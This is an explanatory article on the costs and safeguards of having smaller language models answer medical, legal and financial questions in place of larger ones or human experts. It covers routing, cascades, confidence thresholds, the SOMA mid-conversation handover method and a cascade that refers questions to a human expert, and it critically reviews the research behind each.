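# Safeguards when a smaller model answers medical, legal and financial questions

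## What changes when a smaller model answers, and what an error costs

A large language model is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary prose. Companies sell these models in several sizes, and the larger ones are more capable but cost more to run. Many operators, such as hospitals, banks, legal-advice sites and the AI companies themselves, therefore use a smaller model for some or all of the questions a larger one would otherwise answer. "Small" and "large" are relative, so a model that is small compared with this year's best may be the large one in a cheaper service.

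For most questions, it hardly matters if a smaller model answers. If a meeting summary is clumsy, someone can rewrite it. But a wrong drug dose, a missed filing deadline or bad pension advice can injure or impoverish the person who relied on it, and that person often asked because they couldn't judge the answer themselves. The main safeguards are to withhold any small-model answer that falls below a strict confidence threshold, monitor the service while it runs, and pay qualified people to check answers. All three cost money, which reduces the saving from using a small model. To decide where a safeguard is worthwhile, operators first need to know how often the small model is wrong compared with whoever would have answered instead, and how much harm a wrong answer does.

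### Why operators substitute, and how

Anthropic's small model *Claude Haiku 5.5* costs $0.10 per million tokens of input and $0.50 per million tokens of output for prompts up to 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). *Claude Fable 5.2*, at the top of the company's general range, costs eighty times as much, at $8 and $40. A million questions, each with a 1,000-token prompt and a 300-token answer, would cost $20,000 with Fable and $250 with Haiku. *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna has the same basic price as Haiku. Token prices are a slightly misleading guide to the cost of an answer, because a small model costs much more when it thinks for a long time. Willison paid 0.09 cents to have Haiku draw a picture at its lowest effort setting and 3.4 cents for the same picture at its highest.

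In the simplest form of substitution, fixed replacement, the small model answers every question. Most of the research concerns more selective arrangements. A router picks a model for each question before any model has answered. A cascade lets the small model answer first and passes doubtful cases to a larger model or a person, a step known as escalation. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, a survey by Moslem and Kelleher (2026), points out that a router can use only the question, while a cascade can also use the small model's answer and signs of its confidence. But when a cascade escalates a question to a larger model, the user has to wait for both models to run. Many commercial systems combine routing and cascading.

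The model can also change partway through a conversation. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the bank NatWest and University College London, lists upgrades, routing between providers and fallbacks among the causes. These switches aren't always made to save money. Anthropic automatically sends many Fable 5.2 queries to less capable models when its cybersecurity or biology safeguards flag them. An operator may therefore get a substitute model without having planned for one.

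### Scores, thresholds and what they miss

A cascade sorts answers by a confidence score, a number meant to show how likely each answer is to be right. The score may come from the probabilities the model assigned to its possible answers, from asking the model to grade its own answer, or from a separate checking program. The operator sets an acceptance threshold, and the cascade escalates any answer that scores below it.

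Suppose a small model answers 1,000 questions about medicines and only ever gives two scores:

| Score | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 570 | 30 |
| 0.70 | 400 | 280 | 120 |

With a threshold of 0.90, the service releases the 600 high-scoring answers. Its coverage, the share of questions for which it releases the small model's answer, is 60%. Thirty of the released answers are wrong, so the accepted error rate is 5%. The service escalates the other 400 answers, although 280 of them were already correct.

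These scores are well calibrated: answers scored at 0.95 are right 95% of the time, and answers scored at 0.70 are right 70% of the time. They also have some discrimination, because right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. A model can have either property without the other. If it scored all 1,000 answers at 0.85, it would be perfectly calibrated, since 850 are right, but no threshold could separate the right answers from the wrong ones. A model that discriminates but is poorly calibrated is easier to fix. If it inflated its two scores to 0.99 and 0.93, a threshold of 0.90 would accept every answer, including the 15% that are wrong, but anyone with a set of marked answers could see this and raise the threshold to 0.95. How real small models score on either property has to be measured, and researchers have done this with medical exam questions, for example.

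*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, 2026) lists practical risks of routing, including calibration without discrimination and an average quality target that hides harm to one group. Suppose 60 of the 600 released answers in the example above concern doses for children, and 15 of these are wrong. A quarter of the parents then get a wrong answer, while the service truthfully reports an overall error rate of 5%.

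Discrimination can matter more to an operator than accuracy does. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. No small model replaces a larger one in this study, but the decision is the same: accept the machine's verdict or send it to a clinician. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 on 72.5%, practically a tie. Yet to qualify at an overall reliability of 76%, the arrangement with GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, and the one with Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Over 1,000 audits that is 96 more cases on a clinician's desk. (A target of 76% would be a poor standard for most clinical work, and the gap might look different at 95%.)

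### The acceptance rule

The threshold for escalating a question depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that the small model's answer is right, and q the chance that the alternative, a larger model or a person, would get the question right. Let c be the loss from escalating, and L the loss from releasing a wrong answer.

Releasing the small model's answer has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. Escalating costs c for certain, plus (1 − q)L for the times when the alternative is wrong too. Releasing is at least as good when

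(1 − p)L ≤ c + (1 − q)L

and dividing by L and rearranging gives

p ≥ q − c/L.

The small model may therefore be less accurate than the alternative by at most c/L, the cost of escalating divided by the cost of an error. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved that no other rule has a lower expected cost. They set the cost of an error to 1, so their c corresponds to c/L here.

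Chow's rule, from 1970, covers the case where the alternative is never wrong (q = 1), though no operator has a flawless expert on call. The condition then becomes p ≥ 1 − c/L. In the example in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), declining to answer costs a fifth as much as an error, so a system should answer only when its chance of being right is above 0.8.

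If L is $500 and the larger model costs $0.02 a question, the price of the short Fable answer above, then c/L is 0.00004. If the larger model is right 95% of the time, the small one has to be right at least 94.996% of the time to be worth using. Over a million questions, the operator saves about $20,000, enough to cover 40 extra errors. A small model that is one percentage point less accurate makes 10,000 extra errors, which cost $5 million. A one-point gap is worth accepting only where an error costs less than $2.

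The threshold is very different when the alternative is a human reviewer. Suppose the reviewer charges $20 a question and is right 99% of the time. Then c/L is 0.04 and the threshold is 0.95. To check this, take 100 answers that are each 95% likely to be right. Releasing them all produces five errors on average, which cost $2,500 at $500 each. Sending them all to the reviewer also costs $2,500, made up of $2,000 in fees and $500 for the one expected error.

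So at these stakes there is little reason to use a small model just to save on a larger one's tokens, except on questions where the small model is every bit as good. Most of the money is in sparing the person. (An operator may have other reasons, such as speed, or a rule against sending patient records outside the building.)

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, reached a similar conclusion by experiment. On hard mathematics questions, sending everything to the large model usually beat a cascade once an error cost more than $0.10. When they also priced the user's waiting time at $10 a minute, that threshold rose to $1,000. The exception was a cascade with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as the small model, which stayed ahead in most of the scenarios they tried, including some where an error cost $10,000, even though that model was less accurate on its own than the alternative,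 Llama 3.3 70B. Zellinger and Thomson put this down to the model's skill at judging its own answers. They concede that using the same model to grade all the answers may have biased the results in its favor, and each test had only 250 questions. Still, the result fits the theory that a cascade depends on detecting bad answers.

Applying the rule requires q for the particular question, but operators usually know only the larger model's average. *Signed Rescue Routing* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much operators can miss by relying on an average. It tested two open models, one about twice the size of the other, on multiple-choice questions. The smaller model was right 61.8% of the time and the larger 68.9%. On 12.4% of questions the larger model corrected the smaller one's error, and on 5.3% it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. On about 26% of questions, both models were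 wrong, so escalating would not have helped. Those questions account for two-thirds of the smaller model's errors.

Wang and colleagues then built a router that predicts corrections and reversals separately, and they report that it beats routers that predict only errors. That result is harder to trust, because they also report that when a quarter of questions were escalated, 69% of the escalations were corrections. That would be 17% of all questions, but only 12.4% were available to correct.

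Jitkrittum and colleagues found that an operator can safely rely on the small model's confidence alone if the alternative is about equally reliable on every question. This can go badly wrong if the alternative is a specialist, such as a tax expert who is sent a question about eviction. It can also go badly wrong if the reference answers are unreliable or if live questions come to differ from the ones used in testing. In addition, p is only an estimate, and someone has to set the threshold from a sample of marked answers, which is a separate statistical problem.

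### Harms with a limit instead of a price

The acceptance rule compares the small model with the alternative but sets no minimum accuracy for either. If both are right 60% of the time, the rule accepts the small model's answer. Worse, a less reliable reviewer lowers the threshold. It falls from 0.95 with a reviewer who is right 99% of the time to 0.86 with one who is right 90% of the time.

Zellinger and Thomson estimate L for a wrong medical diagnosis from American malpractice data. They assume a payout of about $500,000, and their other inputs imply that one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit, which gives $333 per error. Elsewhere in the paper they put it at about $1,000. This method leaves out harm to patients who never sue. The result may be a reasonable estimate of a hospital's legal exposure, but it is absurdly low as the cost of a missed cancer.

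*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), short for risk-adjusted deployment efficiency, sorts failures into two groups. The first group contains failures with a price that people can defend, such as a mistaken refund or an hour of wasted staff time. These go into an ordinary calculation, which takes the value of the correct answers and subtracts the cost of computing, retries and human review, along with the probability of each failure times its cost. The second group contains severe failures, such as a serious clinical error or a leak of sensitive personal data, which stay out of the calculation. Each severe failure has a maximum probability, and a system that exceeds any maximum is rejected before anyone compares costs.

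The order matters in practice. For example, service A might save ten cents a question compared with service B, but give dangerous dosing advice three times in 100,000 questions, where B does so once in 200,000. An operator who puts the cost of such an error below $4,000 will choose A, and the malpractice figure is far below that. A limit of one error in 100,000 questions would rule out A, however much it saved.

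Abbas and colleagues set strict conditions for putting a price on a failure. The loss has to include the damage to everyone the failure affects, since a service can otherwise look efficient just because the people it harms are cheap to compensate. A failure should be capped by default, not priced, if it harms people who never accepted the risk or if its price would rest on assumption. Abbas and colleagues want each limit to hold within every affected group as well as on average, which would catch the children's doses in the earlier example. They also argue that operators shouldn't set the limits alone, because a looser limit always makes more deployments look acceptable.

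RADE is a conceptual proposal, and Abbas and colleagues report no trial of it on a deployed service. In their patient-record audits, Chatrath and colleagues similarly set a reliability target first and then look for the cheapest arrangement that meets it, which is some evidence that the calculation is workable on past cases. A cap still depends partly on cost, because somebody has to choose between one in 100,000 and one in a million, and the stricter limit costs more. Caps on rare events are also expensive to verify. An operator who checks 300,000 answers and finds no dangerous one can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000. At $20 a check, that costs $6 million.

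### Why a conversation is harder than a question

People don't give a doctor or a lawyer all the relevant facts in their first question, but all of this assumes they do. Someone might ask whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore knee and mention four messages later that they take a blood thinner, or never mention it because they didn't know it was relevant. The model's confidence in its first answer may have been reasonable given the information it had.

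*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models in simulated conversations covering six kinds of task. They performed 39% worse on average when the details arrived over several messages than when they came all at once. The models tended to guess at missing details, produce a finished answer too early, and then rely on it. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes part of this explanation, because the simulated users never corrected a wrong assumption and rewriting their scattered messages into clearer input recovered much of the loss. The objection is good where users can recognise a mistake, as programmers often can, but weaker for patients, who may behave very much like the passive users in the simulation.

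Early mistakes can cost more because they lead to others. If a wrong answer near the start leads on average to three more, each costing $500, the total loss from the first is $2,000, and the confidence below which it should go to the $20 reviewer rises from 0.95 to 0.98. A service that uses one threshold for every message will send too few answers to review at the start of a consultation, when it also has the least information.

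A large model called in at the ninth message of a conversation may repeat a mistake that a small model made in the second. Khraishi and colleagues had one model write every turn of a conversation except the last, gave the last turn to another model, and compared the result with a conversation written entirely by the second model. They did this for every pairing of nine models, with 200 conversations on each of two tests. On a test of following instructions, switching models changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points, depending on the pairing. About a quarter of the pairings on each test showed a statistically significant effect, far more than chance would produce. The other test asked questions about a passage that stayed in view throughout, yet the new model sometimes kept to the earlier model's answers instead of going back to the text.

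*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites evidence that models struggle to correct themselves unaided but can often fix an error when shown where it is. Khraishi and colleagues recommend that operators record which model wrote each turn and monitor the first answers after a change of model. Some changes improve results. For example, OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano did best on the instruction test when a stronger model had written the opening turns.

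## SOMA: a small model takes over partway through a conversation

In Khraishi and colleagues' switching experiments, the second model's only preparation was reading the conversation so far. In *SOMA*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose training the second model before it takes over. A large model answers the opening messages, a small model trains on those answers, and the small model then handles the rest of the conversation. If the user changes the subject, the large model takes over again.

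The switch to a small model is meant to cut costs. Chat services normally send the whole conversation back to the model with every new message, so a long conversation gets steadily more expensive. Cheng and colleagues measured message lengths in four collections of dialogues, including medical consultations and haggling on Craigslist, and found that the first turns are much longer than the later ones. People set out their problem and then add short replies. Using a large model to process the whole conversation again looks wasteful when the new message is as short as "yes, since Tuesday".

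A short message can still be hard to answer. On multi-turn mathematics problems, accuracy from the seventh turn onward was 46.75% with the full history and 24.88% without it. A small model that takes over late therefore needs to use the earlier turns well.

### How the handover works

The large model answers the first 3 to 12 turns, where a turn is one message from the user and the reply. The system then looks for places where the small model disagrees with it, using a soft prompt of 4 to 64 artificial tokens placed before the conversation in the small model's input. These tokens are adjustable numbers instead of words, and the system tunes them to move the small model's answers as far as possible from the large model's. Each token the large model wrote carries a penalty of −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability that the small model gives to the same token. Tokens with similar meanings carry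 part of the penalty, to discourage paraphrasing. Another term rewards varied output, because the easiest way to make the answers differ would otherwise be to have the small model produce repetitive nonsense.

The system fine-tunes the small model on the large model's answers to the turns where the two models agree least. It uses LoRA, a method that leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The system then discards the soft prompt. The printed formula for choosing the turns seems to be reversed, because it selects the turns with the highest penalty, and the penalty is highest where the small model agrees with the large one. This may only be a mistake in the write-up.

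Before the small model takes over, it has to pass an acceptance gate with two tests. In the first, both models answer a batch of 6 to 24 contexts, and the system turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The gap between two answers is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so it is 0 when the embeddings are the same, and the gaps have to be small. In the second, the embedding of the user's current message has to be close to the average embedding of the opening messages.

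After the handover, the small model reads a summary of the older turns and the full text of the most recent ones. According to the notes to the published *SOMA* code, the summary is one line long. If a background drift check detects that the conversation has moved away from its opening subject, the large model takes over again. The small model can return only by passing the gate again.

All this preparation takes time and computation. In ordinary chatbot conversations of up to four turns, SOMA used 1.2% more tokens than the large model alone and took 4.1% longer. At 13 turns or more, it used 37.2% fewer tokens and took 29.1% less time.

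### Similar answers and correct answers

Cheng and colleagues tested two pairs of open models. Llama 2 7B took over from Llama 3.1 70B, and Qwen3 0.6B took over from Qwen3 8B. The numbers before "B" are billions of parameters, so each small model is at most a tenth the size of the one it replaced. None of the four is current, and Llama 2 dates from 2023.

Three other language models judged how closely each answer resembled the large model's. Across six collections of dialogues, the Llama version of SOMA averaged 93.1 out of 100, compared with 75.1 for Llama 2 without preparation. The Qwen version averaged 75.5, compared with 48.4. RouteLLM, an existing router, scored 92.2 and 74.1, only about a point lower than SOMA.

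For one collection, the competition problems known as MATH, Cheng and colleagues also checked whether the final answers were right. These are the results for the Llama pair:

| Arrangement | Similarity to the large model | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 66.2 | 19.20% |
| Small model, given the large model's earlier answers | 80.3 | 25.03% |
| Small model, fine-tuned without the search for disagreements | 87.6 | 31.46% |
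| RouteLLM | 89.6 | 33.88% |
| SOMA | 90.7 | 41.62% |
| Large model alone | – | 48.34% |

SOMA more than doubles the small model's accuracy after only a few turns of training, but its accuracy is still 6.72 percentage points below the large model's. You couldn't infer that gap from its similarity score of 90.7. RouteLLM scores 1.1 points below SOMA on similarity, but almost 8 points below it on accuracy.

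The Qwen pair makes the similarity score look even less informative. Its similarity on MATH was only 68.7, 22 points below Llama's, but its accuracy fell from 36.48% to 31.14%, a smaller drop than Llama's. The proportional losses were about the same, at 14% of the large model's correct answers for Llama and 15% for Qwen.

By the acceptance rule from the previous section, a loss of 6.72 points is worth accepting only if escalating costs at least 6.72% as much as an error. If the large model's answer costs two cents, the loss is worth accepting only when an error costs less than about 30 cents. Medical questions may well be easier or harder for these models than competition mathematics, but few wrong medical answers cost so little.

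Similarity and correctness differ partly because of how the answers were judged. The judges received the large model's answer as the "reference solution" and had to check the small model's accuracy against it. The large model was wrong on more than half of the MATH problems, and on those problems an answer that copied its mistake should score well and a correct answer should score badly. However, the judges may not always have followed the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that model judges often fail to follow a reference answer that conflicts with what they learned in training. That experiment used deliberately swapped references, so it may exaggerate the problem, but SOMA's scores could reflect both similarity to the large model's answers and the judges' own assessments of correctness.

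The small model may also reach its answers differently from the large model it imitates. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that training a small model on a larger one made their reasoning more similar but did not necessarily preserve how the larger model made decisions.

Cheng and colleagues judged the small model's medical answers only by how similar they were to the large model's. The conversations come from *ReMeDi* (Yan, Pei and colleagues, 2021), which collected almost 97,000 exchanges between patients and doctors from a Chinese medical website. SOMA scored 93.2 on them with the Llama pair and 83.2 with the Qwen pair. A score of 93.2 means that Llama 2 7B gave much the same advice as Llama 3.1 70B. The data include the doctors' own replies, but Cheng and colleagues did not compare the models' answers with them, so it is unknown whether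 a doctor would have agreed with either model.

Other researchers have designed stricter tests. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) scores answers against a physician's reply and gives full marks only if the explanation, next steps, safety warnings and level of urgency all match. An otherwise good answer that leaves out one of the physician's warnings gets half marks. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) is stricter still, because good marks elsewhere can't cancel a confirmed breach of a critical safety requirement. By contrast, a model could get an average similarity of 93 by copying 93 answers out of 100 perfectly and getting the other seven disastrously wrong.

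### What the acceptance bound guarantees

The gate has to decide from a handful of comparisons whether the fine-tuned model is ready. Cheng and colleagues offer a theorem to support that decision. For each context in the batch, take the gap before fine-tuning and subtract the gap after it. Let Δ be the average of these improvements and n the number of independent contexts, which they write as |B|. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true average improvement is at least

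Δ − √(2 ln(1/δ) / n).

The square root is a margin that allows for the chance that the chosen contexts are unrepresentative. The system should switch only if Δ is at least ε plus this margin, which gives confidence that the true improvement is at least ε. In the experiments, ε was between 0.05 and 0.12.

The inequality is standard and correct, but the batches are far too small for it. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and the lowest threshold, it gives:

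| Independent contexts | Margin | Improvement the batch must show |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (smallest batch used) | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 24 (largest batch used) | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 2,400 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

An improvement can't exceed 1, so with six contexts the rule would never allow a switch. With 24, it would allow one only if the gap had shrunk by 0.55, which seems unlikely for two fluent answers to the same question. But SOMA saved tokens in the experiments by switching, so the gate can't have been applying this margin at anything close to 95% confidence. Cheng and colleagues give ranges for the batch size and the threshold but no confidence level. A margin of 0.05 with 24 contexts corresponds to a confidence of 3%.

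No ordinary conversation contains 2,400 contexts. The real margin is also somewhat wider, because turns from one conversation aren't independent. Under the paper's correction for this, if neighboring contexts have a correlation of 0.3 and more distant ones have none, 24 contexts count as about 15, and the margin grows to 0.63.

A bound that used the spread of the improvements could require fewer contexts. The paper's appendix proves a result of this type, which differs from the theorem in the main text. If the improvements had a standard deviation of 0.1, the appendix's formula would give about 64 contexts for a threshold of 0.05 (taking its second constant, b, as 1). But the appendix assumes the improvement is real and calculates how likely the batch is to show it, whereas the gate's decision requires inferring from the batch whether the improvement is real.

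Even with enough data, the theorem would guarantee only that the small model is closer to the large one than it was before fine-tuning. A drop in the average gap from 0.40 to 0.25 would be a solid improvement, but the answers could still be poor. The gate separately requires the answers to be similar in absolute terms. The paper gives another bound for averages over the opening turns, with a margin of 0.78 for 12 turns on a scale from 0 to 1. The textbook version of the inequality halves that to 0.39, which is still too wide to be very useful. Neither bound covers the rate of wrong answers, which can be certified only by using answers that someone has marked.

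The gap itself is also flawed, because embeddings are poor at some distinctions that matter a lot in medicine. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two harmlessly different versions of a sentence about research grants had a cosine similarity of 0.96, and negating one raised it to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes this kind of failure to embeddings mainly capturing the topic. They may therefore fail to separate "take ibuprofen with your other tablets" from "do not take ibuprofen with your other tablets", which are on the same topic.

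Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *QureRadEmbed*, tested whether a general-purpose embedding could identify which of two radiology descriptions was closer to a third, so guessing would be right half the time. It chose correctly 66.1% of the time when the descriptions differed in side (left or right) and 52.1% when they differed in size. After specialized training, accuracy averaged 99.6% across ten such attributes, although on synthetic examples. An operator could put a medical embedding into SOMA's gate, since the code allows other encoders. Using a language model as the judge wouldn't necessarily help, because *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 gave overly high similarity scores to reports that differed by a clinically important negation.

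### A dangerous symptom on the same topic

The drift check worked well when Cheng and colleagues tested it by changing the subject abruptly in the middle of conversations. On the Chinese medical dialogues, it detected 89.6% of the changes, with a false rollback rate of 3.9%. Similarity to the large model fell from 93.2 to 85.7 when they switched rollback off and recovered to 91.1 when they switched it on.

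It isn't entirely clear what the check monitors. In the paper, it compares the user's recent messages with the opening ones, but in the notes to the *SOMA* code, it tracks the gap between the two models' answers, which would require a new answer from the large model at every check. The code waits for two or three failed checks in a row before it rolls back, so the small model would answer at least the first message after a change of subject.

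Suppose a woman writes that her calf has hurt since she went running on Sunday, that she flew home from Singapore last week, and that ice helps a little. The large model treats this as a muscle strain. SOMA fine-tunes the small model on the large model's replies, and the small model passes the gate and takes over. Three messages later, the woman writes that her calf is now swollen and that she gets out of breath on the stairs. She may have a blood clot that has traveled from her leg to her lungs, which can be fatal.

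The drift check may not react to her new message about her calf, because it is close to her earlier ones. A question about renewing her passport would probably have brought back the large model. This is an inference from the paper's definition, which requires the current message to stay close to the average of the opening messages and doesn't take urgency into account. Cheng and colleagues did not test such a case, but they count it as an advantage that short messages which depend on the context can pass the check. The mention of breathlessness might move the embedding far enough to trigger a rollback, depending on the encoder and the threshold. The version in the code might also catch the message if the large model said to call an ambulance and the small one recommended rest, but an operator shouldn't rely on either possibility.

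SOMA has also just trained the small model on replies about a muscle strain, so the model is likely to keep treating the problem as a strain. And SOMA's one-line summary may leave out the flight, which raises the risk of a clot.

The large model's opening replies could easily be wrong, too. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) includes a calf-pain case in which all three models tested gave advice for a muscle strain before asking about clot risk. In another case, a patient with vomiting got advice about food poisoning or dehydration, but none of the models asked about regular medicines, and the patient was taking insulin for diabetes. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) describes a similar weakness in emergency triage, where models stick to the patient's first complaint. SOMA may therefore fine-tune a small model on a premature diagnosis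 and then score the model on how faithfully it repeats that diagnosis.

When the researchers instructed the three models to ask about urgency first, all of them did so in all four test cases. This instruction is a simple way to improve the opening turns. For later turns, an operator could run a separate check for danger signs on every message and escalate whenever it finds one, regardless of topic. Legal advice needs a similar check, because a tenant who has discussed an eviction for eight messages might then mention that the hearing is tomorrow, which makes the matter urgent without changing the topic.

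### When the important fact comes late

SOMA has the large model handle the opening messages, which contain the most text. That makes sense if they also contain the most important facts, but in a consultation they may not. Similarity on the medical dialogues leveled off after only a few turns of preparation, so SOMA could hand a patient over to the small model quite early.

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested handovers in both directions with newer models. It used 535 tasks, such as writing code or solving a word problem, whose requirements arrived one message at a time. Switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 kept 31% of Opus's advantage over Haiku, compared with 86% when Haiku started and Opus finished. These tasks can't be solved until the last requirement arrives, so the model answering at that point matters most. Starting with Haiku achieved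 36% of the possible saving over using Opus throughout, compared with 53% for starting with Opus.

The order of the models had a different effect on software repairs where the full task was clear from the start. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 pair kept 79% of the large model's advantage when the large model went first and 36% when the small one did. (The Claude pair kept almost equal shares, 50% and 47%.) SOMA fine-tunes its small model for each conversation, and Ganz and colleagues did not, so their results don't test SOMA directly. Still, a medical consultation is more like the tasks whose requirements arrive gradually, so in many consultations it may be better for a small model to take the history and a large one to give the advice.

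An operator who still wants to use SOMA's order can first test it by replaying past conversations through the incoming model, which Khraishi and colleagues recommend doing before allowing a switch. A medical service would learn most from replaying conversations in which a danger sign came up late and having a clinician mark the answers.

Cheng and colleagues warn that a small model's answers may get worse if a conversation moves away from where it started, especially in medical, legal and financial assistance. Where errors could cause harm, they call for monitoring, conservative thresholds and human oversight. They also recommend limiting how long operators keep the data, since the system trains on the user's own conversation. They don't specify how conservative the thresholds should be or who should review which answers. Raising the similarity threshold would make the small model's answers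 more like the large model's on average, but it wouldn't help the woman with the swollen calf if both models attributed it to a muscle strain.

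## A cascade on medical exam questions: small model, larger model, human expert

If both models can mistake a blood clot for a muscle strain, the service needs a way to send the question to a person. In *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025), Fanconi and van der Schaar added a human expert as the third tier of their cascade. They tested it on multiple-choice exam questions with an answer key, so the results measure actual errors instead of similarity to a larger model's answers.

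### Two scores and two decisions

The cascade first estimates whether the small model's answer is right. A checker, which can be the small model itself or the larger one, receives the question and the answer and has to reply "yes" or "no" to whether the answer is correct. The raw score is the checker's probability for "yes" divided by its combined probability for "yes" and "no". Using the larger model as the checker costs less than having it answer, because it reads the text and writes a single word. (The experiments priced a written token at five times a token read.)

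Fanconi and van der Schaar then use 100 questions with known answers to fit a Bayesian logistic regression, which converts each answer's raw score into an estimated chance that the answer is right. They call this estimate the confidence, Φ (phi), and its standard deviation the uncertainty, Ξ (xi).

Suppose that 20 of the examples had raw scores like the current one, and 16 of those answers were right. Φ would be about 0.8 and Ξ about 0.09. With 2,000 such examples and 1,600 right answers, Φ would still be 0.8, but Ξ would fall to about 0.009. (A regression also learns from examples with other scores, so the real figures would differ somewhat.)

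The cascade uses the two numbers as follows:

1. If Ξ for the small model's answer is above a limit, the question goes straight to a person.
2. If Ξ is within the limit and Φ is above the acceptance threshold, the service releases the small model's answer.
3. If Ξ is within the limit but Φ is below the threshold, the larger model writes a new answer. The service releases it unless its own Ξ is too high, in which case a person takes over.

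This rule is dangerous because it sets no minimum Φ for the larger model's answer. If the checker rates an answer as almost certainly wrong, with a Φ of 0.10 and a Ξ of 0.03, the service still releases it because the estimate counts as precise. Ξ also shrinks as an operator collects more examples, whether or not the models improve, so a fixed limit would send fewer questions to a person over time. A medical service would also have to refer answers with a low Φ to a person.

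### Adding up errors, computing and referrals

To set the thresholds, Fanconi and van der Schaar combine three costs in one figure, the system risk:

risk = share of wrong answers released + λc × average computing cost + λa × share of questions referred to a person

The weights λc and λa convert costs into an equivalent number of errors. In the experiments λa was 0.1, so ten referrals counted as much as one wrong answer. If a reviewer charges $20, an error is then valued at only $200. The formula also treats the person as infallible. Ignoring computing costs, it is therefore the acceptance rule with an alternative that is never wrong, and a question should go to a person when its answer has more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

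For example, a service that handles 1,000 questions, releases 60 wrong answers and refers 100 questions has a risk of 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.07, excluding the cost of computation. Referring every question would give 0.10.

Fanconi and van der Schaar give a different formula for the actual optimization. Its first term is 1 minus the share of questions that the models answer correctly, which counts every referral as a failure. The service in the example then scores 1 − 0.84 + 0.01 = 0.17, and referring everything scores 1.10. A referral adds 1.1 to the score and a wrong answer adds 1, so referring a question always scores worse than answering it, even wrongly. Either the formula contains a mistake, or the experiments rewarded the system for avoiding the expert.

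The thresholds change while the service runs. Whenever the cascade refers a question to the expert, their answer shows whether the models were right. After every ten of these answers, the system moves each threshold slightly in the direction that lowers the risk. A hard cutoff doesn't show which direction that is, so the system replaces each cutoff with a smooth curve during this step.

The system learns only from the questions it refers to the expert. If the small model is confidently wrong about whether a drug is safe in pregnancy, the service releases the answer, no expert sees it, and the thresholds don't change. An operator could fix this by also sending the expert a random sample of the released answers.

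### Large gains in science, none in medicine

The main experiments paired Llama 1B with Llama 8B on four question sets. Two covered grade-school science, one easy and one harder. The other two were MedQA, which has questions from American medical board exams, and MedMCQA, which has questions from Indian medical entrance exams.

Fanconi and van der Schaar measured how much accuracy the cascade gained for each extra unit of cost, compared with what replacing the small model with the larger one gains per unit. A result of zero means that the cascade did no better than sending a random share of questions to the larger model. These are the results for the yes-or-no check, with standard errors:

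| Checker | Easy science | Harder science | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B (checking itself) | −4.4% ± 16.7 | −5.2% ± 11.7 | −13.6% ± 9.3 | −4.8% ± 9.3 |
| Llama 8B | +118.3% ± 15.8 | +38.1% ± 13.7 | +5.6% ± 9.7 | −3.7% ± 9.2 |

When the larger model did the checking, the cascade was more than twice as cost-efficient on easy science questions but had no clear advantage on either medical exam. (Elsewhere the paper gives the MedQA figure as −6.6%, which is also within the margin of error.) Tests of the same method with three other pairs of Llama and Qwen models gave six more medical results. Five were negative, and none clearly differed from zero.

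This is probably because grading a medical answer requires some medical knowledge. Llama 8B could often recognize a wrong answer about grade-school science, but on a board exam it may have done little better than the model it was checking. In these tests the cascade escalated questions at random, with a probability that depended on the confidence, so the results don't support any particular threshold.

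Fanconi and van der Schaar tested the changing thresholds separately, on 1,000 questions from each set. The cascade accumulated less risk than either model alone with referrals to the expert on three of the sets, but the benefit was unclear on MedQA. They used the answer key in place of a doctor's answers.

The conference version does not change the medical result. The NeurIPS 2025 abstract of *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-Effective Human–AI Decision-Making* mentions a fifth question set, the general-knowledge test MMLU, and reports that the cascade beat single models "in most cases". The poster recommends having the larger model check the small one but reports no separate figures for medicine.

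Llama 1B and 8B are old and weak by the standards of late 2026, so the cascade's failure on medical questions could be out of date. A modern small model may answer more of these questions correctly, but the cascade also needs the model's confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Confidence in newer small models

Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested this at the education nonprofit Khan Academy, using 1,200 conversations in which an AI questioned high-school students about their mathematics. In each of 2,100 decisions, a model judged whether the student had shown that they understood a particular idea. Three experts had labelled every decision, and the majority view counted as correct. The small models gave a verdict, then the probability that it was right, on a scale from 0 to 100.

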